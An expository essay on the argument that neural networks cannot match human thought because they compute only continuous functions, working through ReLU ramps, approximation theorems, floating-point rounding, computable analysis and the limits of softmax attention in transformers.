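# Can neural networks represent the discontinuous functions that human-like thought may need?

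## What does the argument from discontinuity claim?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that transforms numbers through many steps, each of which computes weighted sums and then applies a simple fixed operation. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Current language models are neural networks, and researchers have argued about whether such networks can reproduce logic and grammar for almost as long as they have used them as models of the mind.

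The argument from discontinuity is one reason people give for thinking that they cannot. It starts from a property of the arithmetic inside the network: a small enough change in the numbers that go in makes only a small change in the numbers that come out. Mathematicians call this continuity. Much of human thought looks different. A whole number is even or it is odd, a chess move is legal or it is not, and nothing lies halfway. In standard form the argument runs:

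1. A neural network computes a continuous function of its input.
2. Some part of human thought requires a discontinuous function, one that jumps.
3. Neither a continuous approximation of that function nor anything added to the network supplies the missing part.
4. So neural networks cannot match human thought.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who disputes it must dispute a premise. People who give the argument informally tend to leave out the premise about approximations and additions. That premise matters because, even if thinking involves jumps and networks have none, a very steep slope might serve the same purpose as a jump, or a trivial device after the network might supply one. The textbook chapter *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* gives an example of such a device, in which a small network returns a single number and the user reads its sign as "dog"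 or "cat". The number varies continuously with the input, but the label changes abruptly at zero.

### Functions, continuity and jumps

A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each allowed input, and the inputs can be almost anything. In *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen counts naming a piece of music from a short sample and translating a Chinese text into English as computing functions. He adds that many functions would work for translation, since a text has many acceptable translations. A neural network works only on numbers, so someone has to encode the music or text as numbers first.

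A function f is continuous at an input a if you can keep its output as close to f(a) as you like by keeping the input close enough to a. More precisely, for every output tolerance ε > 0, there must be a distance δ > 0 such that |f(x) − f(a)| < ε for every allowed input x with |x − a| < δ. If this holds at every allowed input a, f is a continuous function.

Consider a step function that returns 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more. Its graph is a flat line, a break, and a second flat line higher up. Let a be 0.5 and the tolerance ε be one half. The inputs 0.49, 0.4999 and 0.499999 all give 0, a full unit away from f(0.5) = 1. However small δ is, some inputs like these lie within δ of 0.5, so no δ works. The function therefore has a discontinuity, or jump, at 0.5, a point where the output changes by a fixed amount however small the change in input.

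A ramp looks similar to a step from a distance, but it is continuous. Suppose a ramp returns 0 up to 0.4, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.5, and stays there. Its slope is never more than 10, so δ = ε/10 works for every ε at every point. A ramp a hundred thousand times narrower would still be continuous, although it would need a δ a hundred thousand times smaller and would look like a step in any drawing.

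Whether a function is continuous depends on which inputs are allowed and how far apart they are. Suppose that no input between 0.4 and 0.5 can ever occur. Then the step function above is continuous, because any two allowed inputs less than 0.1 apart lie on the same side of the gap. It also agrees with the ramp at every remaining input. If only whole numbers are allowed, every function is continuous, because we can choose δ = ½, and the only whole number within that distance of a is a itself. This includes the earlier function that sorts whole numbers into even and odd. Whether that function has jumps becomes a question only once someone specifies what it should return for inputs between whole numbers, such as 2.5.

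Distance is also a matter of choice. The numbers 1999 and 2000 are neighbours, even though they share no digits when written as strings. In *Abstraction, Reasoning and Deep Learning*, Zadrozny (2021) points out that integer addition, parity (whether a string of bits holds an odd number of 1s) and a puzzle about counting digits, all treated as functions on strings, have no canonical continuous extension to the points in between. Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies continuity, can define continuity without distance by declaring certain sets of points "open", but the number of ways to do this on a finite set grows exponentially with the number of points. The claim that a mental task is discontinuous therefore has no definite meaning until we specify the inputs and which of them count as close.

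### A network with two units

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the total. According to Hutter's tutorial *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, the most popular activation function today is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

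Here is a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(10x − 4)
h₂ = ReLU(10x − 5)
y = h₁ − h₂

| x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ramp is flat below 0.4, where both units return zero. Between 0.4 and 0.5 only h₁ grows, and beyond 0.5 both grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. Replacing 10, 4 and 5 with 1000, 499 and 500 narrows the climb to the stretch between 0.499 and 0.5. Hutter gives the general formula, a difference of two ReLUs divided by the width of the climb. It approaches a step as the width goes to zero, but the width can't reach zero with finite weights.

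We can show that the whole network is continuous by working backwards from the output. Suppose y may change by less than ε. This holds if h₁ and h₂ each change by less than ε/2. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so it is enough for 10x − 4 and 10x − 5 to each change by less than ε/2, which they do if x changes by less than δ = ε/20. (The ramp's slope is 10, so δ = ε/10 would also work, but continuity only requires some positive δ.) The same argument works for a deeper network, one layer at a time, with the δ for each layer becoming the ε for the layer before it. After a hundred layers δ may be tiny, but it is still positive. For ReLU networks, *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* describes the result as a surface of flat pieces that meet along folds, like origami.

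The argument assumes that every part of the network is continuous, so it fails if any part jumps. The oldest artificial unit, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. One such threshold unit, set at 0.5, computes the step function exactly. However, Hutter notes that gradient descent cannot train it directly. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small weight changes in the direction that lowers the error, and a small weight change in a threshold unit usually doesn't change its output.

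A second small network shows why it matters which inputs are allowed. The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) use ReLU units to build "exclusive or", the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. One way to write it is y = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). This gives 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when one bit is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1, so it is exactly right on all four valid inputs. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.9, which are not bits, it returns 0.2, a point on the slope between the correct answers 1 and 0.

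### Represent, approximate, learn

Three verbs get mixed up in this debate. A network design can *represent* a function if some setting of its weights computes that function exactly. For example, the two-unit network represents the ramp. A network can fail to represent a continuous function as well as a discontinuous one. No ReLU network represents the continuous curve x² over a whole interval, because the graph of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces.

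To *approximate* a function is to come within a chosen error of it, so the meaning depends on how we measure the error. We can use the largest gap over all inputs (the worst-case error) or the gap averaged over inputs (the average error). The best-known result about networks, the universal approximation theorem, uses the worst-case error. Several groups proved versions of it around 1989. According to the theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any ε > 0, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within ε of the function at every input in the region. Hutter states that any continuous activation function works unless it is a polynomial.

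A network *learns* a function when training on examples gives it suitable weights. It must be able to approximate a function to learn it, but that ability doesn't guarantee learning. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make this point in *Why machines will still not rule the world* against people who cite the theorem as proof that networks can do anything. They argue that the theorem establishes that the weights exist but leaves open whether training on finite data will ever find them. *My argument against AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that artificial networks can represent the rule-governed symbol manipulation of classical AI but denies that deep learning learns it.

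### Where readers meet the claim

Many people come across the argument's starting point in Nielsen's chapter. Its title refers to "any function", but the text soon adds that networks approximate functions and do not in general compute them exactly, and that the theorem covers only continuous functions. If a function makes sudden, sharp jumps, Nielsen writes, "it won't in general be possible to approximate using a neural net". He finds this unsurprising because the networks themselves compute continuous functions. LibreTexts' *Two caveats* reprints the passage as a separate page in an online course library.

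A reader who stops at this caveat has the premise about networks and half of the premise about approximation. But Nielsen immediately adds that a continuous approximation of the discontinuous function is often good enough, and that the limitation is usually not important in practice. By the end of the chapter, he again says that a network can compute any given function. Strictly, this contradicts the caveat, so two people could read the same chapter and reach opposite conclusions.

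Cognitive science has a serious version of the premise about human thought. In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) describe the mind in two ways. The brain seems to compute with quantities that vary by arbitrarily small amounts. This helps explain why knowledge about the word *lock* carries over to *fasten*, since a network codes words of similar use as nearby lists of numbers. But language, logic and planning also seem to run on symbols, and a symbol either is an A or it isn't. For example, *unlockable* can mean "not able to be locked" or "able to be unlocked", depending on whether *un-* attaches to *lockable* or *-able* to *unlock*, and symbolic grammar has no structure halfway between the two. They call the puzzle of how one brain can be both kinds of computer the Central Paradox of Cognition. They think continuous computation can itself realise this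 kind of structure, so they do not conclude that networks must fail, and they would reject the premise that nothing continuous can do what symbols do.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic systems remain useful for describing what people do, while neural networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds and brains approximate those systems. If people only approximate their own rules, the premise that thought requires a discontinuous function needs a new defence.

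Zadrozny comes closest to making the whole argument in print, but he poses it as a question. He suggests that abstraction involves a change of representation and so introduces conceptual "discontinuities" (the quotation marks are his, and he says he is not sure how to think about abstraction mathematically). The theorems about networks cover continuous functions, so he asks whether, if deliberate reasoning needs discontinuities, there are problems that networks cannot solve. But he also notes that infinitely many continuous functions on the real numbers fit his puzzle on digit strings, so the theorems ought to apply to it. He is troubled that nothing in the data singles out one of these functions.

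Alan Turing had earlier considered the opposite objection, that the nervous system is continuous and so a digital machine, which moves in discrete steps, could not imitate it. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) recounts his reply that a discrete machine can come so close that an observer would have trouble telling the two apart.

### "Cannot" and "does not yet"

The argument's conclusion is that networks of the kind in question *cannot*, even in principle, do the thing, whatever their size, data or training. Other researchers currently make equally strong claims. Bui (2025) argues that general intelligence cannot emerge from present neural network designs "regardless of scale". Landgrebe and Smith call artificial general intelligence, a machine with a human's general intelligence, impossible and "not merely distant or difficult". They think human intelligence comes from a system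 too complex and too changeable for mathematics to model. This reason doesn't depend on discontinuity, and they accept that the approximation theorem shows that what networks can represent "is not the bottleneck".

A failed test supports a much weaker claim. Zadrozny trained networks on the "look and say" puzzle, in which each line is the previous one read aloud: 1, then 11 ("one 1"), then 21 ("two 1s"), then 1211. After 2 million training examples, his best run made 33 errors on 10,000 test strings. But when he gave such networks the puzzle's own sequence, one of them answered 112211 to the input 11, where a child would say 21. He infers that the networks had not understood the rule. His description of the data suggests that no training input was as short as 11, which makes that error weaker evidence. However, the same network also got a 14-digit line wrong, and that length was within its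 training range. Even on the harshest reading, the result shows only that a few small networks did not learn the rule from those examples. Showing that neural networks cannot learn it would require an argument that covers every network.

Other arguments for *cannot* concern different obstacles. One, which uses a checkerboard pattern as its example, is that training may be unable to find a network with sharp jumps even if one exists. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that conceptual reasoning needs programs instead of smooth maps. Defenders of the argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems hold that mathematical insight is beyond any computer, whether or not its operations are continuous.

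## Can a neural network represent a jump?

The two-unit network described earlier can climb as steeply as we like but never vertically. How much this matters depends on how we measure the error. A tiny network can make the average error as small as we like, but the worst-case error of any continuous function is at least half the height of the jump, however large the network.

### Half the height of the jump

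Suppose a function f jumps by J at the point a. Then, however small a distance δ we choose, there are two inputs x and x′ within δ of a whose outputs differ by at least J. Let g be any continuous function, and let E be its worst-case error, so that g stays within E of f at every input. We can get from f(x) to f(x′) in three moves, first to g(x), then to g(x′), then to f(x′). The first and last moves cover at most E each, so

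J ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ E + |g(x) − g(x′)| + E.

Because g is continuous at a, the middle term approaches 0 as δ shrinks to 0, while J and E stay the same. So J ≤ 2E, which means the worst-case error is at least J/2.

The proof assumes only that g is continuous, so it covers networks of every size and depth, and polynomials too. The bound is tight because the constant function ½ has a worst-case error of exactly ½ against a step from 0 to 1. By this measure, a network that copies the step almost everywhere is no better than one that outputs ½ for every input. Worst-case error is therefore a poor guide to how useful a network is for a task with jumps.

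The proof also requires allowed inputs on one side of the jump to be arbitrarily close to allowed inputs on the other, so the bound doesn't apply when a gap separates the two sides.

### A ramp against a step

Take the step that returns 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others, and compare it with this ramp:

r(x) = ReLU(kx + ½) − ReLU(kx − ½)

The ramp works like the earlier two-unit network, but climbs with slope k between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k). It equals the step everywhere outside this band, which has width 1/k. At k = 100, the band is 0.01 wide.

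Inside the band, the graphs of the step and the ramp form two triangles, one on each side of zero. Each triangle has a base of 1/(2k) and a height of ½, so its area is 1/(8k), and the total area is 1/(4k). The average error over an interval of length 1 that contains the band is therefore 0.0025 at k = 100. At x = 0 the step returns 1 and the ramp returns ½, so the worst-case error is ½ for every k.

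| k | Width of the band | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000025 | 0.5 |

Steepness has a price. With two units in one layer, a slope of k needs weights that grow with k. A deeper network can share out the work, since two ramps in a row with a slope of 10 each make a slope of 100. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025), in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, point out that the slope stays finite even when a ReLU network processes its own output again, any fixed number of times. They conclude that no such network computes the step. Nor can it read off the first binary digit of a real number, which changes from 0 to 1 at one half. (Whether gradient descent would find steep weights is a separate question.)

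The other drawback is sensitivity to noise. Inside the band, the ramp multiplies any error in the input by k, so at k = 100 an error of 0.001 in x changes the output by 0.1. Outside the band, an error has no effect unless it is large enough to reach the band. A steeper ramp therefore makes fewer inputs sensitive to small errors, but it amplifies those errors more. A true step is the extreme case, because at zero even the tiniest error can change the output by 1. Any system that draws a sharp line has this problem near the line, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

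### What the approximation theorems say

In George Cybenko's 1989 version of the universal approximation theorem, the units of a single hidden layer (between input and output) use any continuous activation function σ that tends to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very large ones. Then for every continuous function f on the unit cube [0,1]ᵈ and every ε > 0, there is a finite sum

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

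with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube. Here each wⱼ is a list of d weights, and wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. The number of units N depends on f and ε, and the theorem puts no limit on it. Because of the J/2 bound, we can't drop the condition that f is continuous while keeping this measure of error.

In the same year, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White dropped the continuity condition but used a weaker measure of error. Their theorem covers all measurable functions, which include practically every function anyone could write down, with or without jumps. For any probability distribution over the inputs, any measurable f and any ε > 0, there is a network g with one hidden layer that differs from f by more than ε with probability less than ε. The network may be badly wrong on those inputs, but if all the outputs of f and g lie between 0 and 1, the average error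 is below 2ε.

This works because of Lusin's theorem, which says that if f is measurable, we can remove a set of inputs with as small a probability as we like and leave a closed set on which f is continuous. For the step, we can remove a thin strip around zero. We can then extend what remains of f to a continuous function on the whole cube, filling in the removed part with slopes. A network can approximate that extension in the worst-case sense, so it is close to f everywhere outside the removed set. Cybenko used the same reasoning to show that a network can reproduce any division of the cube into finitely many measurable classes, except on a set of small volume.

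This guarantee can be weak. Suppose f returns 1 for every fraction and 0 for every irrational number, so it jumps at every point. A network that always returns 0 has an average error of zero over the interval from 0 to 1, because the fractions have a total length of zero. But every ordinary number that a computer stores is a fraction, so the network would be wrong on every input it received. The problem is that the average covers the wrong inputs. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White allow any distribution, so we can fix this by putting all the probability on the inputs that actually occur. Still, a small average error means little unless we know which inputs it covers, and even then it can hide a failure on rare inputs that matter.

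### The price of a sharp boundary

These theorems don't specify how large the network must be. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2017) gives the required size for functions that are smooth or constant within regions and jump at the boundaries between them. Its example is a material under stress, which either breaks or stays intact, with a sharp transition between the two.

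Let d be the number of inputs, and let β measure how smooth the boundary is (β = 2 means roughly that its curvature is bounded). Measure the error by the Lᵖ norm, which raises the gap to the power p, averages over the inputs and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the average error. For regions with constant values, Petersen and Voigtlaender construct a ReLU network with error below ε and at most

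c · ε^(−p(d−1)/β)

nonzero weights, where c doesn't depend on ε. The number of layers doesn't depend on ε either.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. If the network misplaces the boundary by a distance s, its output is wrong on a share of the inputs proportional to s. That makes an Lᵖ error of about s^(1/p), so an error of ε requires s to be about εᵖ. The boundary is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, and it takes about s^(−(d−1)/β) weights to describe it to within s. Substituting εᵖ for s gives about ε^(−p(d−1)/β) weights. As p grows, the largest gaps between the network's output and the function count for more, and the exponent grows without limit. In the limiting case, the worst-case error, no number of weights is enough.

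With two inputs, β = 2 and the average error, the exponent is ½, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 requires ten times as many weights. With twenty inputs, the exponent is 9.5, and halving the error can require about 700 times as many weights. This would make image recognition impractical if every pixel counted as a separate dimension. Petersen and Voigtlaender therefore also study labels that depend on only a few features, which a smooth function computes from the raw input. The number of features then replaces d in the exponent.

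They also prove that this rate can't be improved by more than a logarithmic factor. A network with few weights, each stored in a limited number of bits, is a short description of a function, and there are too few short descriptions to cover all the functions that need approximating. Because this argument only counts descriptions, it applies to any fixed activation function that returns 0 at 0, including one that jumps. Adding a final operation that picks the largest output doesn't improve the rate either. So when there are two or more inputs, most of the weights needed to represent a sharp category go to tracing its boundary, and networks that can jump need them too.

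### Exact jumps

The simplest way to represent a jump exactly is with threshold units, which Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe as mathematical models of biological neurons. Each unit divides the input space along a flat surface and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Four units can mark out a triangle. Three of them each output 1 on the inner side of one edge, and the fourth adds their outputs and outputs 1 only when the total reaches 3, so the network outputs exactly 1 inside the triangle and 0 outside. The same method works for any convex region with finitely many flat sides, and further units can join such regions together. But finitely many threshold units can't mark out a circle exactly, because all their boundaries are straight.

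A network of continuous units can represent a jump exactly if there are only finitely many inputs. Hutter gives a theorem that a network with T units in one hidden layer can fit any T data points exactly, provided its activation function is continuous and isn't a polynomial. Sorting points into classes can take far fewer units. He calculates that 360 units are enough to correctly label all 70,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, though the images may first need tiny random changes to remove coincidences in how the points line up. The network is guaranteed to be right only on the images it was built for, so it could mislabel new ones.

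A much more sweeping result comes from Ismailov (2020), in *A Three Layer Neural Network Can Represent Any Multivariate Function*. It builds on a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957, which says that every continuous function of several variables can be put together from continuous functions of one variable and addition. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen read this theorem as a description of a network. The network has d inputs and 2d + 1 middle units, numbered from k = 0 to 2d, which compute

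z_k = φ(x₁ + ck) + λφ(x₂ + ck) + … + λ^(d−1)φ(x_d + ck),

and its output is h₀(z₀) + … + h₂d(z₂d). The function φ and the constants λ and c are the same for every target. Only the outer functions h_k change with the target, and for continuous targets they are continuous too. Ismailov proves that if the outer functions can be any functions at all, the same network represents every function on the cube exactly, no matter how many jumps it has. For two inputs, five middle units are enough.

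Ismailov's proof treats every value of every outer function as an unknown. Each input point x then gives a linear equation in which 2d + 1 of these unknowns add up to the target's value at x. These infinitely many equations could contradict each other only if some finite combination of their left-hand sides cancelled out. Kolmogorov's theorem rules this out, because such a cancellation would force a fixed relation on the values of every continuous function at those points, and a continuous function can take any values at finitely many points. The equations are therefore consistent. To get a solution, the proof uses Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory which guarantees that certain objects exist without producing them. He calls his method "highly nonconstructive" and doubts that the theorem has direct practical uses.

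This network puts the jump in an activation function. Ismayilova and Ismailov (2023), in *On the Kolmogorov neural networks*, show that a single outer function g can replace all the others, so that only g depends on the target. If the target is bounded and has a jump, g must have one too, since otherwise the whole network would be continuous. With one input the trick would be obvious, because a single unit can represent any function if we use that function as its activation function. Hutter describes a similar trick for fitting data, using one unit with a custom activation function, and calls it "useless". Ismailov's theorem lets us change the activation functions as well as the weights for each target, so it doesn't show that ReLU networks, or any others with fixed continuous units, can represent a jump.

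### Rounding is a step function

So far we have assumed exact numbers, but computers run networks on floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format has at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values. After each addition or multiplication, the hardware rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. The graph of this rounding is a staircase, with a jump halfway between each pair of neighbouring numbers.

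Two additions are enough to turn rounding into a visible jump. Between 8,388,608 (2²³) and twice that number, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1 apart. If we add 8,388,608 to a number x between 0 and 1 and then subtract it, exact arithmetic gives x back. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.499 becomes 0 and 0.501 becomes 1, because the hardware has to round the first sum to a whole number. This is a two-layer network with weights of 1 and no activation function, and it computes a step at 0.5. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) gives a related example, the expression (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which equals 1 in exact arithmetic but evaluates to 0 if δ is so small that 1 + δ rounds to 1.

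In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that floating-point networks can represent any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, once its values are rounded to floating-point numbers. For nearly all the activation functions that people use, some network returns exactly those rounded values at every floating-point input in that range. This holds even for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. With exact arithmetic, a network using the identity as its activation function could only compute a weighted sum plus a constant. The result also implies that any floating-point program that takes finite inputs and eventually stops has an equivalent made only of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no branches or loops.

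The theorem also covers robustness. A simple way to check a network's robustness is to track the lowest and highest value that each unit can take over a range of inputs. This check usually overestimates how far the output can vary, but it is exact for the networks that Hwang and colleagues construct. So if an ideal classifier gives the same label when its input changes slightly, some network matches the classifier's labels and passes the check.

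*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) brings the result closer to real hardware. A rounded sum depends on the order of the additions, and different graphics chips add in different orders. Software also computes activation functions with small errors. Park and colleagues allow for both and find that four layers are still enough for ReLU, tanh, GELU and most other common activation functions, over nearly the whole range of the number format.

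Cosine is an exception. A network can represent every function only if its first layer can give different outputs for any two different inputs, and a cosine network can't always separate 0 from the smallest positive number. A weight large enough to separate them would produce values too large for the number format when multiplied by larger inputs. With a smaller weight, both inputs land near the top of the cosine curve, which is so flat there that their outputs round to the same value. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) extends the positive results to gradients, the slopes that training software computes to adjust the weights.

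A network that exactly represents a typical function from one 32-bit number to another needs weights that hold about 17 gigabytes of information, roughly as much as a full table of the function's values. There are so many such functions that a typical one can't be described in far fewer bits. With two input numbers, the table grows to about 74 exabytes, or 74 billion gigabytes.

A defender of the argument from discontinuity could also say that rounding is an incidental feature of the hardware. This is fair for ordinary networks, since the jumps in 32-bit arithmetic are about one ten-millionth in size near the number 1, and most trained networks would behave much the same with finer rounding. But the first premise, that a neural network computes a continuous function, then describes an idealised network. The network that actually runs accepts finitely many inputs, and on those inputs alone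 every function is continuous, for the same reason as with whole numbers. (The tokens that a language model reads are also finite in number.) If we extend the network to all real numbers by rounding each input first, its function generally has jumps.

### Bits from continuous voltages

The hardware that does the rounding is made of parts whose voltages change continuously. In 5-volt TTL chips, a logic gate treats any input below 0.8 volts as 0 and any input above 2.0 volts as 1. Its output stays below 0.4 volts for a 0 and above 2.4 volts for a 1. As the input moves between 0.8 and 2.0 volts, the output changes steeply but continuously. Circuits use only the flat parts of this curve, on either side of the steep region. Because the limits for outputs are stricter than those for inputs, each gate also removes a little noise from the signal. Voltages do cross the middle region when a bit changes,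 but a clock delays the next step until they have settled.

Networks can use gaps in the same way. Bournez and colleagues encode a string of bits as a single number in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The number lies between ¼ and ½ if the first bit is 0, and between ¾ and 1 if it is 1. Because no valid number falls between ½ and ¾, the small network ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3) outputs the first bit exactly, with a slope of only 4.

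In the 1990s, researchers used encodings like this to show that a continuous network, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer. Bournez and colleagues do it with only three units in each layer. So a continuous network can follow exact rules on symbols, as long as the codes for different symbols stay a fixed distance apart.

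### Computers and real numbers

Gaps between possible inputs don't help when the input can be any real number. A digital computer can't read all the digits of a real number x, so it has to work from approximations. It can read x to within a thousandth, then a millionth, and so on to any precision. A program computes a function f in this sense if, for every ε > 0, it eventually stops and returns a number within ε of f(x), whichever valid approximations of x it receives. A basic theorem of computable analysis, the study of such programs, is that every function they compute is continuous.

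To prove this, suppose the program has returned an answer within ε of f(x). It stopped after finitely many requests for approximations of x, so it used x only to limited accuracy. If those approximations were slightly more accurate than required, they are also valid for every x′ close enough to x. Given the same approximations, the program would return the same answer for x′, so that answer must also be within ε of f(x′). Therefore f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most 2ε. Since this holds for every ε, f is continuous at x.

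A program with the line "if x is at least 0, return 1, otherwise return 0" works perfectly on stored numbers, but not on real numbers available only through approximations. If x is exactly 0, every approximation is also compatible with a slightly negative number. The program must either keep refining the approximation forever or return an answer at some finite accuracy and be wrong for some inputs. The same problem applies to an exact threshold unit, so no digital computer can compute one for all real inputs given by approximations.

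Bournez and colleagues run into this obstacle when they want a network to turn a real number into bits. No continuous function can turn an interval of numbers into separate codes without going through invalid values, so any such converter must fail on some inputs. They therefore run two converters, one on a slightly shifted copy of the input, so that at least one always gives a valid approximation. A warning signal marks possible errors. This is enough if the function to be computed is continuous, because nearby approximations lead to nearby answers, but at a jump, two equally valid approximations can lead to answers a full jump apart.

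Digital circuits have a physical version of this problem, called metastability. When a circuit samples a voltage just as it is changing, its output can hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. Designers make the resulting failures rare by giving the output more time to settle, but they can't eliminate them.

The limit on real inputs therefore applies to every digital program, including the symbolic programs that critics of neural networks often propose instead. If this limit meant that networks can't match human thought, it would mean that those programs can't either.

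## Does continuity limit a language model?

A language model's input is a prompt, a list of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) from a fixed vocabulary, rather than an arbitrary real number. The model returns a probability for each token that might come next. Whether continuity limits such a model depends mainly on whether prompts have a maximum length.

### Prompts of limited length

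Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and no prompt is longer than 1,000 tokens. There are then about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, which is a finite number. The model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so any two different prompts are at least some minimum distance apart. Every function on these prompts is therefore continuous, for the same reason as with whole numbers. Because of these gaps, the worst-case error also no longer has to be at least half a jump.

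The earlier exclusive-or network, ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), is a small example, since it is exactly right on all four pairs of bits. Parity extends exclusive or to longer strings, and the network can be extended in the same way. If s is the number of 1s in the string, then

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3) + …

zigzags between 0 and 1. It returns 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even, and a string of n bits needs n units. So continuous units can represent parity exactly at any given length, but the network has to grow with the string, and it is only guaranteed to be right up to the length it was built for.

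The same reasoning applies to every other task on prompts of limited length, including those that look like all-or-nothing decisions. It doesn't make these tasks practical, because nobody could build a network that stored a separate answer for each of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

### Choosing a token is a step

A language model's network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2.001, "no" has a score of 2.000, and every other token scores far lower. Then "yes" has a probability of about 50.02%, and a model that always writes the most probable token answers "yes". If the score of "yes" falls to 1.999, the model answers "no". The answer is a step function of the two scores, and it jumps where they are equal.

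Many systems instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. The probabilities vary continuously with the scores, but each token drawn is still a single item from the vocabulary.

The model adds the chosen token to its text and reads it back before choosing the next one. A jump therefore happens once per token, inside the process that produces the answer, whereas in the earlier example a user only reads off the label "dog" or "cat" at the end. So although the network's scores are a continuous function of its input, the whole system that writes text does not compute a continuous function.

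A defender of the argument can reply that the choice is only as good as the scores. If two long prompts need different answers but the network gives them almost the same scores, the choice between tokens will depend on a tiny difference. This can happen in a transformer, the network design behind current language models.

### Attention is an average

In a transformer, information moves between positions through *attention*. A position gives each position it can see a score e, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

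wᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).

The model then uses these weights to average the contents of the n positions. In most current language models, each position's average covers only that position and earlier ones.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that these weights must shrink as the prompt grows. If D is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the top of the fraction is at most exp(highest score) and the bottom is at least n·exp(lowest score), so no weight can exceed exp(D)/n. The vocabulary is finite and each layer is continuous, so the numbers inside the network stay within fixed bounds however long the prompt is. D therefore has a fixed ceiling, and every weight falls towards zero as n grows.

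How soon this matters depends on D. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The average D across its attention heads was 5.69, and the largest was 14.78. From these values we can calculate the most weight that a single token could receive, if it had the highest score and all the others had the lowest:

| Tokens in the prompt | Greatest weight at D = 5.69 | Greatest weight at D = 14.78 |
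|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 6.9% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% |

So a typical head in this model can't single out one token among 4,000, but its sharpest head still could among a million. The theorem is about what happens as the number of tokens grows without bound, and a model with large enough weights can still single out a token in prompts far longer than any it will receive.

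Veličković and colleagues showed the effect on a small scale by training a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On these sets, the head put almost all its weight on the right item. As they repeatedly doubled the number of items, the weight spread out until it was nearly even. Setting softmax's temperature to zero would give all the weight to the highest-scoring item, but large transformers tend to train badly that way. Setting it to zero after training makes errors worse, because on long inputs the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

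### Parity and other sensitive functions

Averaging causes the most trouble for parity, because flipping any one bit changes the answer. A function's *sensitivity* at an input is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the output. For parity on n bits, sensitivity is n at every input, which is the highest possible value.

An attention head that weighs n bits equally computes the share of 1s. Flipping one bit changes this share by 1/n. The rest of the network must turn that small change into the opposite answer, which requires a slope that grows with n. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proves a general version for transformers with softmax attention. Exchanging one input symbol, other than the last, changes the final internal state by at most a constant divided by n, where the constant depends on the network's weights.

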